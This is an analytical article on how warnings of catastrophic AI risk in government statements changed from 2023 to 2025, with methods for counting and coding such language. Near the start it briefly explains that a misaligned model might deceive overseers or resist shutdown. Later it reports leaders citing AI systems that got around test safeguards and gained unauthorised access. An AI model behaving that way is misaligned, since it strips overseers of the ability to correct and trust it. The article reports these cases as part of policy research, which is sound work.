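# How far catastrophic-risk language declined in official AI statements, 2023 to 2025

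## The 2023 warnings and the claim that they faded

In 2023 several governments began to warn in official texts that the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm. Over the next two years many of them wrote more about growth, investment and national leadership in AI, and commentators concluded that competition had replaced the worry of 2023. Then, in the autumn of 2026, dozens of governments signed new texts with strong warnings about AI risk. Any decline in official warnings therefore lasted roughly from the end of 2023 through 2025 and does not describe how governments write about AI today.

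### Frontier AI and the fear of catastrophe

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so older models drop out of the category as more capable ones appear. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write, translate, program and answer questions in many fields, whereas most earlier systems did one job, such as playing Go or recommending videos.

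The phrase became common in 2023, when the policy researcher Markus Anderljung and co-authors proposed special rules for models that "could possess dangerous capabilities", such as help with cyber or biological attacks. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), explains the reasoning. The computing power behind the most capable models was growing about fourfold a year, so only a few companies could build them, and a government could regulate those companies without regulating anyone else. Critics replied that such rules would centralise power and draw effort towards speculative dangers.

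Researchers who feared catastrophe thought it could happen in two ways. People might use a model to do damage they could not do unaided, for instance by following its instructions for making a pathogen. Or the model might act against the wishes of the people running it. Developers train a model on examples and rewards rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they have no reliable way to confirm that it has learned the aims they intended. A capable system with the wrong aims could have reason to deceive its overseers or resist being switched off, since it could not pursue those aims once it stopped running. Researchers call the mismatch of aims misalignment, and the feared result loss of control.

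The physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had both published similar warnings in 2014, but politicians mostly set them aside. As Ritchie and colleagues recount, a House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that the real risks of AI were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". A year later Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy followed directly.

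### From one sentence to a summit

The change in 2023 began outside government. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. In a white paper that same month, however, British ministers put growth ahead of emerging risks and judged it "premature" to regulate the models themselves.

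On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside such dangers as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) and two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Microsoft executives also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

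The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* asked for AI risk to be treated as a priority, but did not propose specific measures such as a pause, a law or a new institution. According to its preamble, the statement was meant to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to let experts see how many others took them seriously. Its brevity probably also made it easier for people who disagreed about remedies to sign together. Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, went further in the press release and called for international effort on the scale of the work to prevent nuclear war.

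Several Chinese professors signed the statement, as did a few people who held public office, including the US congressman Ted Lieu and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang. But no government was a party to it.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that same month. Ritchie and colleagues report that they discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. Sunak announced a summit in June. His government had recently promised £100 million for an AI taskforce meant to secure "sovereign capabilities". It then shifted the taskforce's focus towards safety, appointed Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter, to lead it, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. By the end of the year the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models.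 Britain's best-known AI safety institution was therefore first presented in the language of competition, and that language changed within months.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November. Members of Sunak's party objected to inviting China, but his team thought an agreement without it would mean far less. China attended and endorsed the final declaration, as did the United States and the European Union.

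### Four kinds of official statement

An official statement is a text that someone issues or speaks in a public capacity. People write the four kinds that matter here for different reasons, which affects how much readers can learn from each.

Every signatory to a declaration has to accept every sentence, so a text with many signatories tends towards mild wording. A refusal to sign can be as informative as a signature, provided the reason is known. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes quite different motives to them. A British spokesperson complained that the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The Americans reportedly disliked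 its multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

A single government issues a national strategy to set priorities, assign work to ministries and attract investors. Competition language is common in these documents. The British National AI Strategy of 2021 set out a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower" and left future work on catastrophic risks to a section at the end. The American executive order belongs in the same group. It is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it.

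The record of a legislative hearing mixes the words of office-holders with those of invited witnesses, such as Altman, who testified before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. If a committee invites different witnesses, the vocabulary of its hearings can change even when no legislator has changed their mind. Parliamentary debates have no witnesses, but members can cite outside warnings, as the Conservative MP Damian Collins did when he mentioned the pause letter during a debate on a data protection bill.

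Leaders don't need anyone else to sign their speeches, so they can change their tone quickly and adapt it to the audience and the occasion. Speeches are also easy to quote selectively. In a speech at the Royal Society shortly before Bletchley, for example, Sunak said both that AI companies should not be left "marking their own homework" on safety and that Britain would "not rush to regulate".

### The claim that competition replaced safety

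People who claim that the warnings faded usually point to the Paris summit of February 2025. Mark Scott wrote in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) that attention to safety, including the long-term fear that AI might destroy humanity, had given way to the pursuit of economic gain. Rob Reich, a senior fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), described a major shift from risk and safety to "AI opportunity and national self-interest" in the institute's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025). There was good evidence for both accounts. JD Vance, the US vice president, had told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and within days the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

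The claim is that between late 2023 and 2025 safety wording, and catastrophic-risk language in particular, became rarer in official statements while competition language became more common. Scott and Reich were both writing within three weeks of a single summit, and neither offered a count of how often such terms appeared. The claim's starting point is also doubtful. Scott described AI policymaking as having focused "almost exclusively on safety" until recently, which is hard to reconcile with the British white paper of March 2023 or the American controls of October 2022 on exports of advanced chips to China. Sunak had called the Bletchley summit to discuss safety, whereas President Emmanuel Macron, as host in Paris, wanted to discuss adoption and investment. Comparing the two summits will therefore exaggerate any change in what governments were writing elsewhere.

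The claim that the warnings faded also needs an end date, because official texts again described routes to disaster in 2026. On 21 September, a group of leaders headed by those of Norway and Finland wrote in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) that frontier AI poses "serious risks to safety and security" if not properly managed, and that AI must stay under human control. They cited recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. Seven weeks later, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), committing to work on misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, on model misalignment and on loss of control. Neither text contains the words "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophic".

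Support for the September call has grown. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017. That comparison leaves out the years in dispute, so it cannot show whether concern fell and then recovered.

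The return is uneven. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries missing from the September call at its launch. Britain, France and Japan signed in Paris in November, but the United States, China and India were not among the first signatories there. The White House still uses the older vocabulary. Its June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents federal policy as a way for the country to continue "to dominate globally". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence".

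### Main documents and changes of government

- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit, and 29 parties sign the Bletchley Declaration.
- 21–22 May 2024: South Korea and Britain hold the AI Seoul Summit. CSIS counts 11 signatories to its declaration, and China is not one of them. Leading developers make voluntary safety commitments.
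- July 2024: Labour wins the British general election and Keir Starmer succeeds Sunak.
- January 2025: Donald Trump returns to the US presidency and rescinds Biden's order. Starmer's government publishes its AI Opportunities Action Plan.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit, where 61 countries and regional blocs sign the declaration.
- July 2025: Trump releases an AI Action Plan aimed at removing regulations that his administration considers onerous.
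- 2 June 2026: Trump signs an order that, in the words of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a "voluntary framework" for government access to frontier models before release.
- 21 September 2026: leaders publish the call for control of frontier AI. By this date Andy Burnham is British prime minister.
- 9 November 2026: governments and companies sign the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security.
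- 23 November 2026: Barbados and the UN host a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calls there for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) records.

### Two questions

It is unclear how deeply governments agreed in 2023, since they can sign a joint text out of shared conviction or merely because they don't object to the wording. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which suggests real common ground. But China was absent from the Seoul declaration six months later, and Sunak was reluctant to regulate even while he was warning of the dangers, which suggests the agreement was limited. If it was, the 2025 texts may have exposed differences that were there from the start.

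Both Britain and the United States changed government between the Bletchley and Paris summits, so part of any difference in wording may come from new speakers rather than from anyone changing their own language. A more basic difficulty is that no count can measure the change until it is clear which words to count. Two informed observers of the 2025 Paris summit disagreed about whether safety was in its texts: Scott wrote that it was "baked into" the final declaration, while Caroli wrote that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official summit documents.

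## Which words count as catastrophic-risk language

Scott and Caroli could disagree about the Paris texts because "safety" has no fixed meaning in official writing. A government can use the word for a chatbot that leaks personal data or for a model that its operators can no longer switch off. Catastrophic-risk language covers only statements that AI could cause mass death, extinction, or a lasting loss of human control. This definition depends on what a passage means, so no list of words can match it exactly. Lists are still useful because anyone can apply one quickly and check the result.

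Words about AI danger fall into three groups. Explicit terms name the worst outcomes, mechanism terms describe how those outcomes could happen, and general safety terms may or may not refer to catastrophe. Competition terms are in a separate list. Each entry below includes its other grammatical forms, so "compete" also covers "competing".

| Kind of wording | Words to search for |
|---|---|
| Explicit terms | extinction, existential, catastrophic |
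| Mechanism terms | loss of control, misalignment, autonomous replication, self-replication, biological weapon, bioweapon, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) |
| General safety terms | risk, safe, safety |
| Competition language | race, dominance, win, leadership, compete, sovereignty |

### What the safety lists catch and miss

"Extinction" is the most reliable word in the table, since it has few other uses in a text about AI. "Existential" is less reliable, even among specialists. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) says that the dominant school of research on existential risk defines it by the loss of very large amounts of value rather than by human extinction. Under that definition, a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs could be an existential catastrophe.

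Officials also use "existential" for dangers that have nothing to do with AI. Boyd and Wilson's *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (2020) found 97 mentions of existential risks in the UN's digital library, 67 of them about nuclear war. The transcript of a March hearing (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026) includes the phrase "existential threats posed by Russia". Anyone counting the word therefore has to check that AI is the supposed cause.

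The explicit list also misses warnings that use other words. For example, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes Fang Binxing, the director of a Chinese network security laboratory, who wrote in 2020 that AI systems willing to harm people to survive would bring "disasters for humanity". Adding "severe" to the list would catch the "severe risks" of the 2024 Seoul summit, but also unrelated phrases such as "severe delays" and "severe shortages".

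Searching for mechanism terms, which name a specific way AI could cause harm, finds less dramatic warnings. In its October 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, the G7 asks companies to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers and "self-replication", as Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues note in *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024). Officials who write for engineers may well prefer such terms to talk of extinction, because a company can test for self-replication.

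The list includes "loss of control" and "misalignment" rather than "control" and "alignment" because the shorter words are too broad. "Control" can mean any way of steering an AI system, and "alignment" can mean agreement with one user's wishes or with the values of a whole society, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. A search for "control" would also count every mention of export controls on chips. However, the stricter phrases miss some relevant passages, such as the Bletchley Declaration's warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which describes the worry quite precisely but contains no term from the list.

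General safety terms cover much more than catastrophic risk. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a survey of existing classifications, lists 1,725 categories and sub-categories of AI risk from 74 documents, including breaches of privacy. "Safe" is nearly as broad. A 2024 UN General Assembly resolution, which Wasil and Durgin also quote, describes "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems as inclusive, privacy-preserving and "sustainable development-oriented", among other things. The networking company Cisco, in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), defines AI safety as helping systems behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values". A company could meet either description without considering the risk of mass death.

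"Trust and safety" is especially easy to misread as catastrophic-risk language. Technology companies use the phrase for the teams that deal with fraud, abuse and harmful content, and in policy writing it often means consumer protection. Scott's article on the Paris summit had "trust and safety" in its headline, so the decline he described covered more than warnings of catastrophe. A count of general safety terms can't establish whether such warnings became rarer or continued.

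### Competition language

Competition language is wording about dominance, winning a race, leadership, competitiveness or sovereignty in AI. For example, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" by saying that the United States should "outrace" China in innovation rather than burden developers with European-style rules. It also quotes President Trump's aim for his AI Action Plan, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

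Most of these words also have unrelated uses. "Leadership" can be a courtesy, as when Kamala Harris, then US vice president, opened a speech in London by thanking the American ambassador for "extraordinary leadership". "Competition" may refer to antitrust law, which promotes rivalry among companies, not between countries.

Critics of the race also have to use the word "race". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that uses it five times while arguing that the American–Chinese race for AI dominance began as a fiction and that companies benefit from the story. An official who made the same argument would score as high as Cruz.

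Metaphors cause the opposite error. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports on American officials who cast the United States as a superhero and China as a supervillain. No sensible word list would include either noun. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) describes a subtler case from Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, where participants cast some approaches to governing AI as infeasible or even anti-American. A witness can appeal to national rivalry in this way without mentioning a race.

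### Harris and the meaning of "existential"

Harris spoke in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined the Bletchley summit (*Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris, 2023). She began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and with "AI-formulated bio-weapons" that could endanger millions of lives. She said people often called these existential threats because they could endanger humanity's existence.

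Harris then applied the word "existential" to smaller groups and individuals. She asked whether the harm was not existential for a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, or the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She ended by asking whether disinformation was not existential for democracy.

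"Existential" occurs six times in Harris's speech but refers to humanity as a whole only once. A simple count would rank the speech among the strongest warnings of 2023, although Harris was arguing that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". This broad definition was deliberate. A White House official's briefing note, preserved in The American Presidency Project's *VP Supplemental Pool visit to London #2* (2023), lists three goals for the speech, including defining AI safety to cover risks from the potentially catastrophic to bias and misinformation.

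Scoring the speech at zero would be just as wrong. Harris called the threats to humanity profound "without question" and said they demanded global action. She wanted other harms to be considered alongside them. She also used "safety" broadly. The word occurs nine times and covers the new AI Safety Institute, a programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals, and the safety of communities. Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023) opened with her call for stricter standards to protect consumers.

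### When the existential threat is losing

In September 2025 Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, told reporters at a gas industry conference in Italy that "the real existential threat right now" was that the country could lose the AI arms race for lack of electricity, not a degree of climate change, as Schonhardt and Hiar reported in *Burgum* (2025). He also made this point at an economic summit in Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming*.

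Burgum used an explicit term, "existential", purely to talk about competition. He feared that the United States would have too little AI, and his remedy was more power stations for data centres. If many officials talked this way in 2025, a count of "existential" could have held steady while warnings about AI itself disappeared.

### Mark Beall's two races

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, used both vocabularies in earnest. In his written testimony for a 25 June 2025 hearing of the U.S. House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, he told members that the United States was in two AI races with China.

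Beall described two races. One was for "commercial dominance", a familiar contest for economic, military and geopolitical advantage, which he wanted America to win through deregulation and faster deployment. He called the other, a race toward artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), "humanity against time and our own creation". Such systems could destroy electrical grids and develop incurable viruses if they were in the wrong hands or lacked guardrails. He said this race "cannot be won – only survived", and suggested talks with Beijing and perhaps a treaty.

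The testimony runs to about 540 words, and a count by hand gives these results:

| List | Matches in Beall's testimony |
|---|---|
| Explicit terms | 4: "existential" three times, "catastrophe" once |
| Mechanism terms | 0 |
| General safety terms | 2: "risk" and "risks" |
| Competition language | 19, including "race" ten times |

Beall's warning to Congress, one of the bluntest it heard that year, never uses "safe" or "safety". It also contains no terms from the mechanism list, because Beall wrote of "super-viruses" rather than biological weapons. The totals also overstate the division between the risk and competition vocabularies. His first "existential" comes in a sentence about headlines on the race with China, and eight of the nineteen competition terms occur where he describes the superintelligence race or ways to survive it.

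Whether China is in that race at all is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That dispute matters for policy, but not for classifying Beall's words. He asserted both the race and the danger, so his testimony is a good reason not to treat competition language as the opposite of a warning. Subtracting one count from the other would make him look like an enthusiast for the race who mentioned disaster in passing.

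Pérez-Urbina (2025) faced a similar problem in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, a study of 14 texts by AI company leaders and other prominent figures. He scored each text on the difference between passages for and against excessive trust in technology, and on how evenly the two sides were balanced. Together, the scores distinguish one-sided advocacy or criticism from texts that present both sides. For official statements, it is simpler to keep the safety and competition counts separate.

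### Four things to record for each passage

A word list can count a denial of danger as a warning, because a speaker usually has to name a danger in order to dismiss it. Vance did this with AI safety in Paris. *Trump says developing AI is a critical race, downplaying fears* (Feng and Martínez, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump played down industry fears that AI could destroy humanity and described developing AI as a critical race against China.

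The remedy is to use the lists only to find passages and then have a person read them. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by AI committees in American states, used a simple version of this method. Its coders counted sentences that stated a risk, such as data leaking, but not sentences that only raised a topic, such as "data privacy is important". They then matched each risk to a category in the AI Risk Repository. However, they gave every mention equal weight regardless of emphasis, which would not be precise enough to settle a dispute about how seriously governments took catastrophic risk.

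The hard cases suggest recording four things for each passage:

- **Outcome:** what the speaker says could happen. This separates Burgum's lost race from Beall's disaster.
- **Scale:** how many people it would affect, from one person to all of humanity. This separates Harris's pensioner from her bioweapons.
- **Route:** how AI would bring it about, for instance through misuse or loss of control.
- **Stance:** whether the speaker asserts the danger, notes that others fear it, or rejects it.

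A passage counts as catastrophic-risk language if the speaker asserts that AI could cause mass death, extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Passages in which the speaker only notes the danger, or rejects it, need separate tallies. So do passages that describe a possible route to catastrophe but don't state the outcome. Excluding them would omit most technical warnings, while counting them in full would attribute to their writers a claim they did not make.

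| Phrase | Outcome | Scale | Route | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris: bio-weapons that could "endanger the lives of millions" | Mass death | Millions | Misuse of AI to design weapons | Asserts |
| Burgum: "we could lose the AI arms race" | Defeat by a rival | One country | Too little electricity | Asserts |
| Bletchley Declaration: "unintended issues of control" | Not stated | Not stated | Failure of human control | Asserts |

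Only Harris's phrase counts as full catastrophic-risk language. Burgum's counts as competition language, even though he called the prospect existential. The Bletchley phrase belongs in the tally of routes.

Readers will disagree most about stance. Wasil and Durgin quote Representative Don Beyer, who said he didn't think Congress should ignore "the end of humanity" as long as thoughtful people worried about it. He was reporting other people's fear, but he also wanted action, even if the odds were one in a thousand. Under the rule, his statement counts as noting the danger, and a reader can add that he took it seriously.

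Conversely, Pérez-Urbina found that company leaders often acknowledged risks only as a preamble to proposing more technology. A reader who sees only the acknowledgement will record it as an assertion, so the passage should be at least a paragraph long. Even then, readers should record what the speaker asserted, not the motive, because two careful readers can agree on the words far more easily than on the speaker's sincerity.

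### Relabelling

A fixed list of words can't account for relabelling, which means keeping an activity or a concern while changing its name. After Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, every later mention of the body used "security" instead of "safety", even where the staff went on doing the same tests. A count would show a decline in safety wording unrelated to anyone's opinion of the danger.

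Adding "security" to the list would fix that example but create a new error, because "safety" and "security" can mean different things. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses "safety" for unintended failures and "security" for deliberate attacks, though policymakers often use the terms interchangeably. Under that distinction, a terrorist getting a model's help with a pathogen is a security problem, and a model resisting its operators is a safety problem. A government could therefore move from "safety" to "security" and keep its warnings about misuse while dropping those about loss of control. Recording whether each statement mentions misuse, loss of control or both would reveal this. The change is probably relabelling if loss of control still appears under the new name, but the government may have narrowed its concern if it doesn't.

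Translation adds a further difficulty because Chinese technical writing has long used one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, as Zhao (2026) explains in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*. His opening example is the British institute's new name, in which the change from "safety" to "security" disappears in ordinary Chinese. A count of "safety" in the English version of a Chinese official text therefore partly measures the translator's choices. The Chinese word is also broad in other ways. A national standard for generative AI, which Wasil and Durgin quote, warns about models able to deceive humans or copy themselves, but its main "security risks" include content that violates socialist values.

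The technology itself can also get new names. Beall treated superintelligence as a danger to be survived, whereas the White House announced an "era of super intelligence" in September 2026 as an achievement. The word describes how capable a system is, not what it might do, so it belongs on none of the lists.

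## How a change in official wording is measured

After choosing which words and passages to look for, researchers need a number they can compare across years. The simplest is a raw count of how often a term occurs. It can show that a warning survived, since one clear use of "extinction" in a 2025 strategy would disprove the claim that the word had vanished from strategies. But a raw count also rises when officials write more or longer texts, so it is a poor guide to how prominent the warnings were.

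### Rates and shares

The usual correction for length is the rate per 1,000 words:

rate per 1,000 words = (number of uses ÷ total number of words) × 1,000

Mark Beall's testimony used four explicit terms in about 540 words, or about 7.4 per 1,000 words. A national strategy of 27,000 words would need about 200 explicit terms to match that rate. Strategies spend most of their length on skills, data centres and procurement, so a low rate in a strategy doesn't prove that its writers were less worried than Beall.

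Researchers also have to decide how to combine documents. If a 500-word declaration uses "catastrophic" twice and a 49,500-word strategy never uses it, pooling the words gives 0.04 uses per 1,000 words, while averaging the two documents' rates gives 2. Pooling lets the longest documents dominate the result, while averaging counts every document equally, whatever its length. Either method can be reasonable, but an analyst has to use the same one throughout.

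The total volume of AI talk also matters, because it has grown. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) found that speeches about AI and related technologies in 33 parliaments rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. If warnings of catastrophe had kept a constant share of all speeches over that period, their share of AI speeches would still have fallen by 38%, because legislators were talking more about other AI topics.

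Measuring the share of documents or speakers that use a term at least once removes the effect of repetition, so Harris's speech would count once even though it uses "existential" six times. A share also corrects for growth in the number of documents collected. In *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of company annual reports, the number of reports mentioning AI risk rose about 23-fold between 2020 and 2025, from 28 to 643. The share rose only about 15-fold, from 2.8% to 41.2%, because the study covered more reports each year.

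The share of documents that mention a risk counts a passing mention as much as a chapter, and long documents have more room for passing mentions. Some researchers therefore grade the coverage. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 3, on which a document has good coverage of a risk only if it refers to the risk clearly and specifically in several sentences. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post, scores 21 governance texts from 0 to 3 across eight areas of risk. Of the combinations of text and area, 30% had only a mention and 12% had substantive provisions, two groups that a yes-or-no count would have combined.

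### Human coding

In content analysis, people sort passages into categories using written rules. *Large language models in climate and sustainability policy* (2025) contrasts this with discourse analysis, which interprets language within its social setting. Leach's study of the Senate hearings is also interpretive, so it doesn't produce a figure to track over time.

To measure a decline, researchers would first write a codebook that defines catastrophic-risk language and settles borderline cases. Two coders would then classify the same sample separately. Where practical, they should not see dates or speakers' names, since a coder who expects warnings to fade may be less likely to count the same words as a warning in a 2025 text than in a 2023 one. The coders would compare their answers, clarify the rules and test them on fresh passages before coding the rest.

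Simple agreement between coders can be misleading when the category is rare. Imagine two coders who each mark 10% of passages as catastrophic warnings and who agree on 90% of all passages. They would agree on 82% by chance alone, because most passages contain no warning. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this invented example, kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Of the passages that one coder marks as warnings, the other marks only half. A modest decline measured by these coders would be very weak evidence of a real change. Even a high kappa shows only that coders apply the rule consistently, which well-trained coders can do even if the rule is bad.

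### Topic models

A topic model is a statistical program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together across many documents. It then estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. A researcher reads the groups and names them, for example "national security". The method needs no word list, so it can reveal a theme that nobody thought to search for.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) points out that older topic models ignore word order and so lose some of the meaning. Such a model represents a sentence asserting that AI could cause extinction in almost the same way as one denying it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) used a newer kind of model that compares numerical representations of meaning. It can group passages that make similar points in different words, so it might place Beall's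 "super-viruses" closer to other people's "biological weapons".

Neither kind of topic model is good at detecting a rare subject. If a long strategy has two sentences about extinction, the model will probably group them under a larger topic about security. The subject can also be missing from the input if the model is given only short summaries. Carvão and colleagues describe an earlier study by Ha of 204 AI bills in the US Congress, which used summaries of 10 to 50 words. Summaries that short would leave out most clauses about loss of control. Topic models are better at detecting broad changes, such as a shift from regulation towards investment.

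Carvão and colleagues also used TF-IDF, which weights words by how well they distinguish one document from the rest. This is useful for describing a single bill, but it could be misleading for tracking a warning, because a phrase that appeared in every declaration would receive little or no weight.

### Scoring by a language model

A large language model can apply a codebook to far more text than people could read. The researcher gives the model the definition and a passage, asks for a category or a score, and checks a sample of the answers against human coding. Chueri and Törnberg's model agreed with a human coder at a kappa of 0.95 on their main sample of speeches but 0.68 on a deliberately difficult one. Catastrophic-risk language has many difficult cases, as Harris and Burgum showed, so 0.68 is probably the better guide to how well a model would code it.

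The largest project of this kind, run by researchers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, rates AI laws, orders and standards. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the best-performing model to classify more than 950. Six documents are too few to establish how well a model handles a risk that appears in only a few percent of texts.

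The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the model tended to record documents as covering a risk when they only contained language about governance. Its *AI Governance Map* adds that the model misapplied the category "governance failure", which had ranked among the most covered risks, so that result was unusable. A similar error with "loss of control" could produce a false decline or hide a real one.

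Carvão and colleagues warn that answers from commercial models vary with the prompt and the model. Anyone measuring a trend should therefore score every year with the same model version and instructions. Removing names and dates would also help, although a model could still recognise a famous text such as the Bletchley Declaration, and the text's reputation could affect the score.

### What published studies have measured

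Many content analyses examine AI policy, but few measure catastrophic-risk language directly. Chueri and Törnberg studied what legislators say about AI and work. Carvão and colleagues scored texts on five policy goals, one of which combines safety and security. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) measures, among other things, how strongly governments present AI as a driver of development in strategies from 13 African countries.

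*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) analyses arguments about existential risk in texts by campaigners and authors, not governments. Wasil and Durgin collected warnings from officials and experts in the United States and China. They looked specifically for people who acknowledged extreme risks or security threats, so their collection can't show how common such warnings were. *What Washington Says About AGI* used a language model to score members of Congress on their concern about existential risk, but only at one point in time. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found little about long-term risk in Swedish public debate.

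None of these studies tracks catastrophic-risk language in government texts from 2023 to 2025. The evidence for a decline comes mostly from small counts and close reading, which are especially vulnerable to changes in who is speaking and to chance.

### The turnover effect

An average can fall even though nobody has changed their wording, because different people or bodies are doing the writing. Let wᵢ be the share of documents that come from group i, and rᵢ that group's rate per 1,000 words. The average rate is the sum of wᵢ × rᵢ over all groups. Its change between two years splits exactly into two parts:

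change in average = Σ (mean wᵢ × change in rᵢ) + Σ (mean rᵢ × change in wᵢ)

"Mean" is the average of the two years' values. The first sum is the same-speaker change, and the second is the turnover effect. The following figures are invented, and all the documents are the same length.

| Invented example | Documents in year 1 | Documents in year 2 | Rate in both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bodies | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 5 |
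| Economic ministries | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 |

The average is (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4 in the first year and (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × 1) = 1.8 in the second, a fall of 47%. Neither group's rate changed, so the same-speaker change is zero. The turnover effect is (5 × −0.4) + (1 × 0.4) = −1.6, which accounts for the whole fall.

If the safety bodies had also cut their rate from 5 to 4, the second-year average would be 1.6 and the total fall would be 1.8. The same-speaker change would account for 0.4 of that fall and turnover for the other 1.4. It would be accurate to report a 53% decline, but that would not mean that officials had halved their warnings.

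The result depends on whether the analyst treats the office or the individual as the speaker. A difference between Sunak's speeches and Starmer's is a change in one speaker's wording if the speaker is the British prime minister's office, but a change of speaker if it is the individual. For hearings, the analyst also needs to separate legislators from witnesses. *CoCoHD* (2024), a dataset of congressional hearings, makes this possible by supporting analysis by participant as well as by hearing.

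Turnover in who writes the statements still changes what the public hears. A government that gives its AI strategy to an economic ministry may do so because it worries less about safety. The formula measures how much of the fall came from the change of authors, but not the reason for that change.

### Small samples

The summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris each produced one main declaration. If one declaration uses "catastrophic" once and the next omits it, the count falls by 100%, but a single drafting decision could explain the drop. In a text as short as Beall's, adding or removing one counted word changes the rate by almost 2 per 1,000 words.

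A fall from one use to none is weak evidence in speeches too. If a minister uses a word once per speech on average, and the uses are scattered at random, about 37% of speeches won't contain it, with no change in the minister's habits. Ten speeches without the word are stronger evidence, but even if they were a random sample, the true share of speeches containing it could be as high as about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

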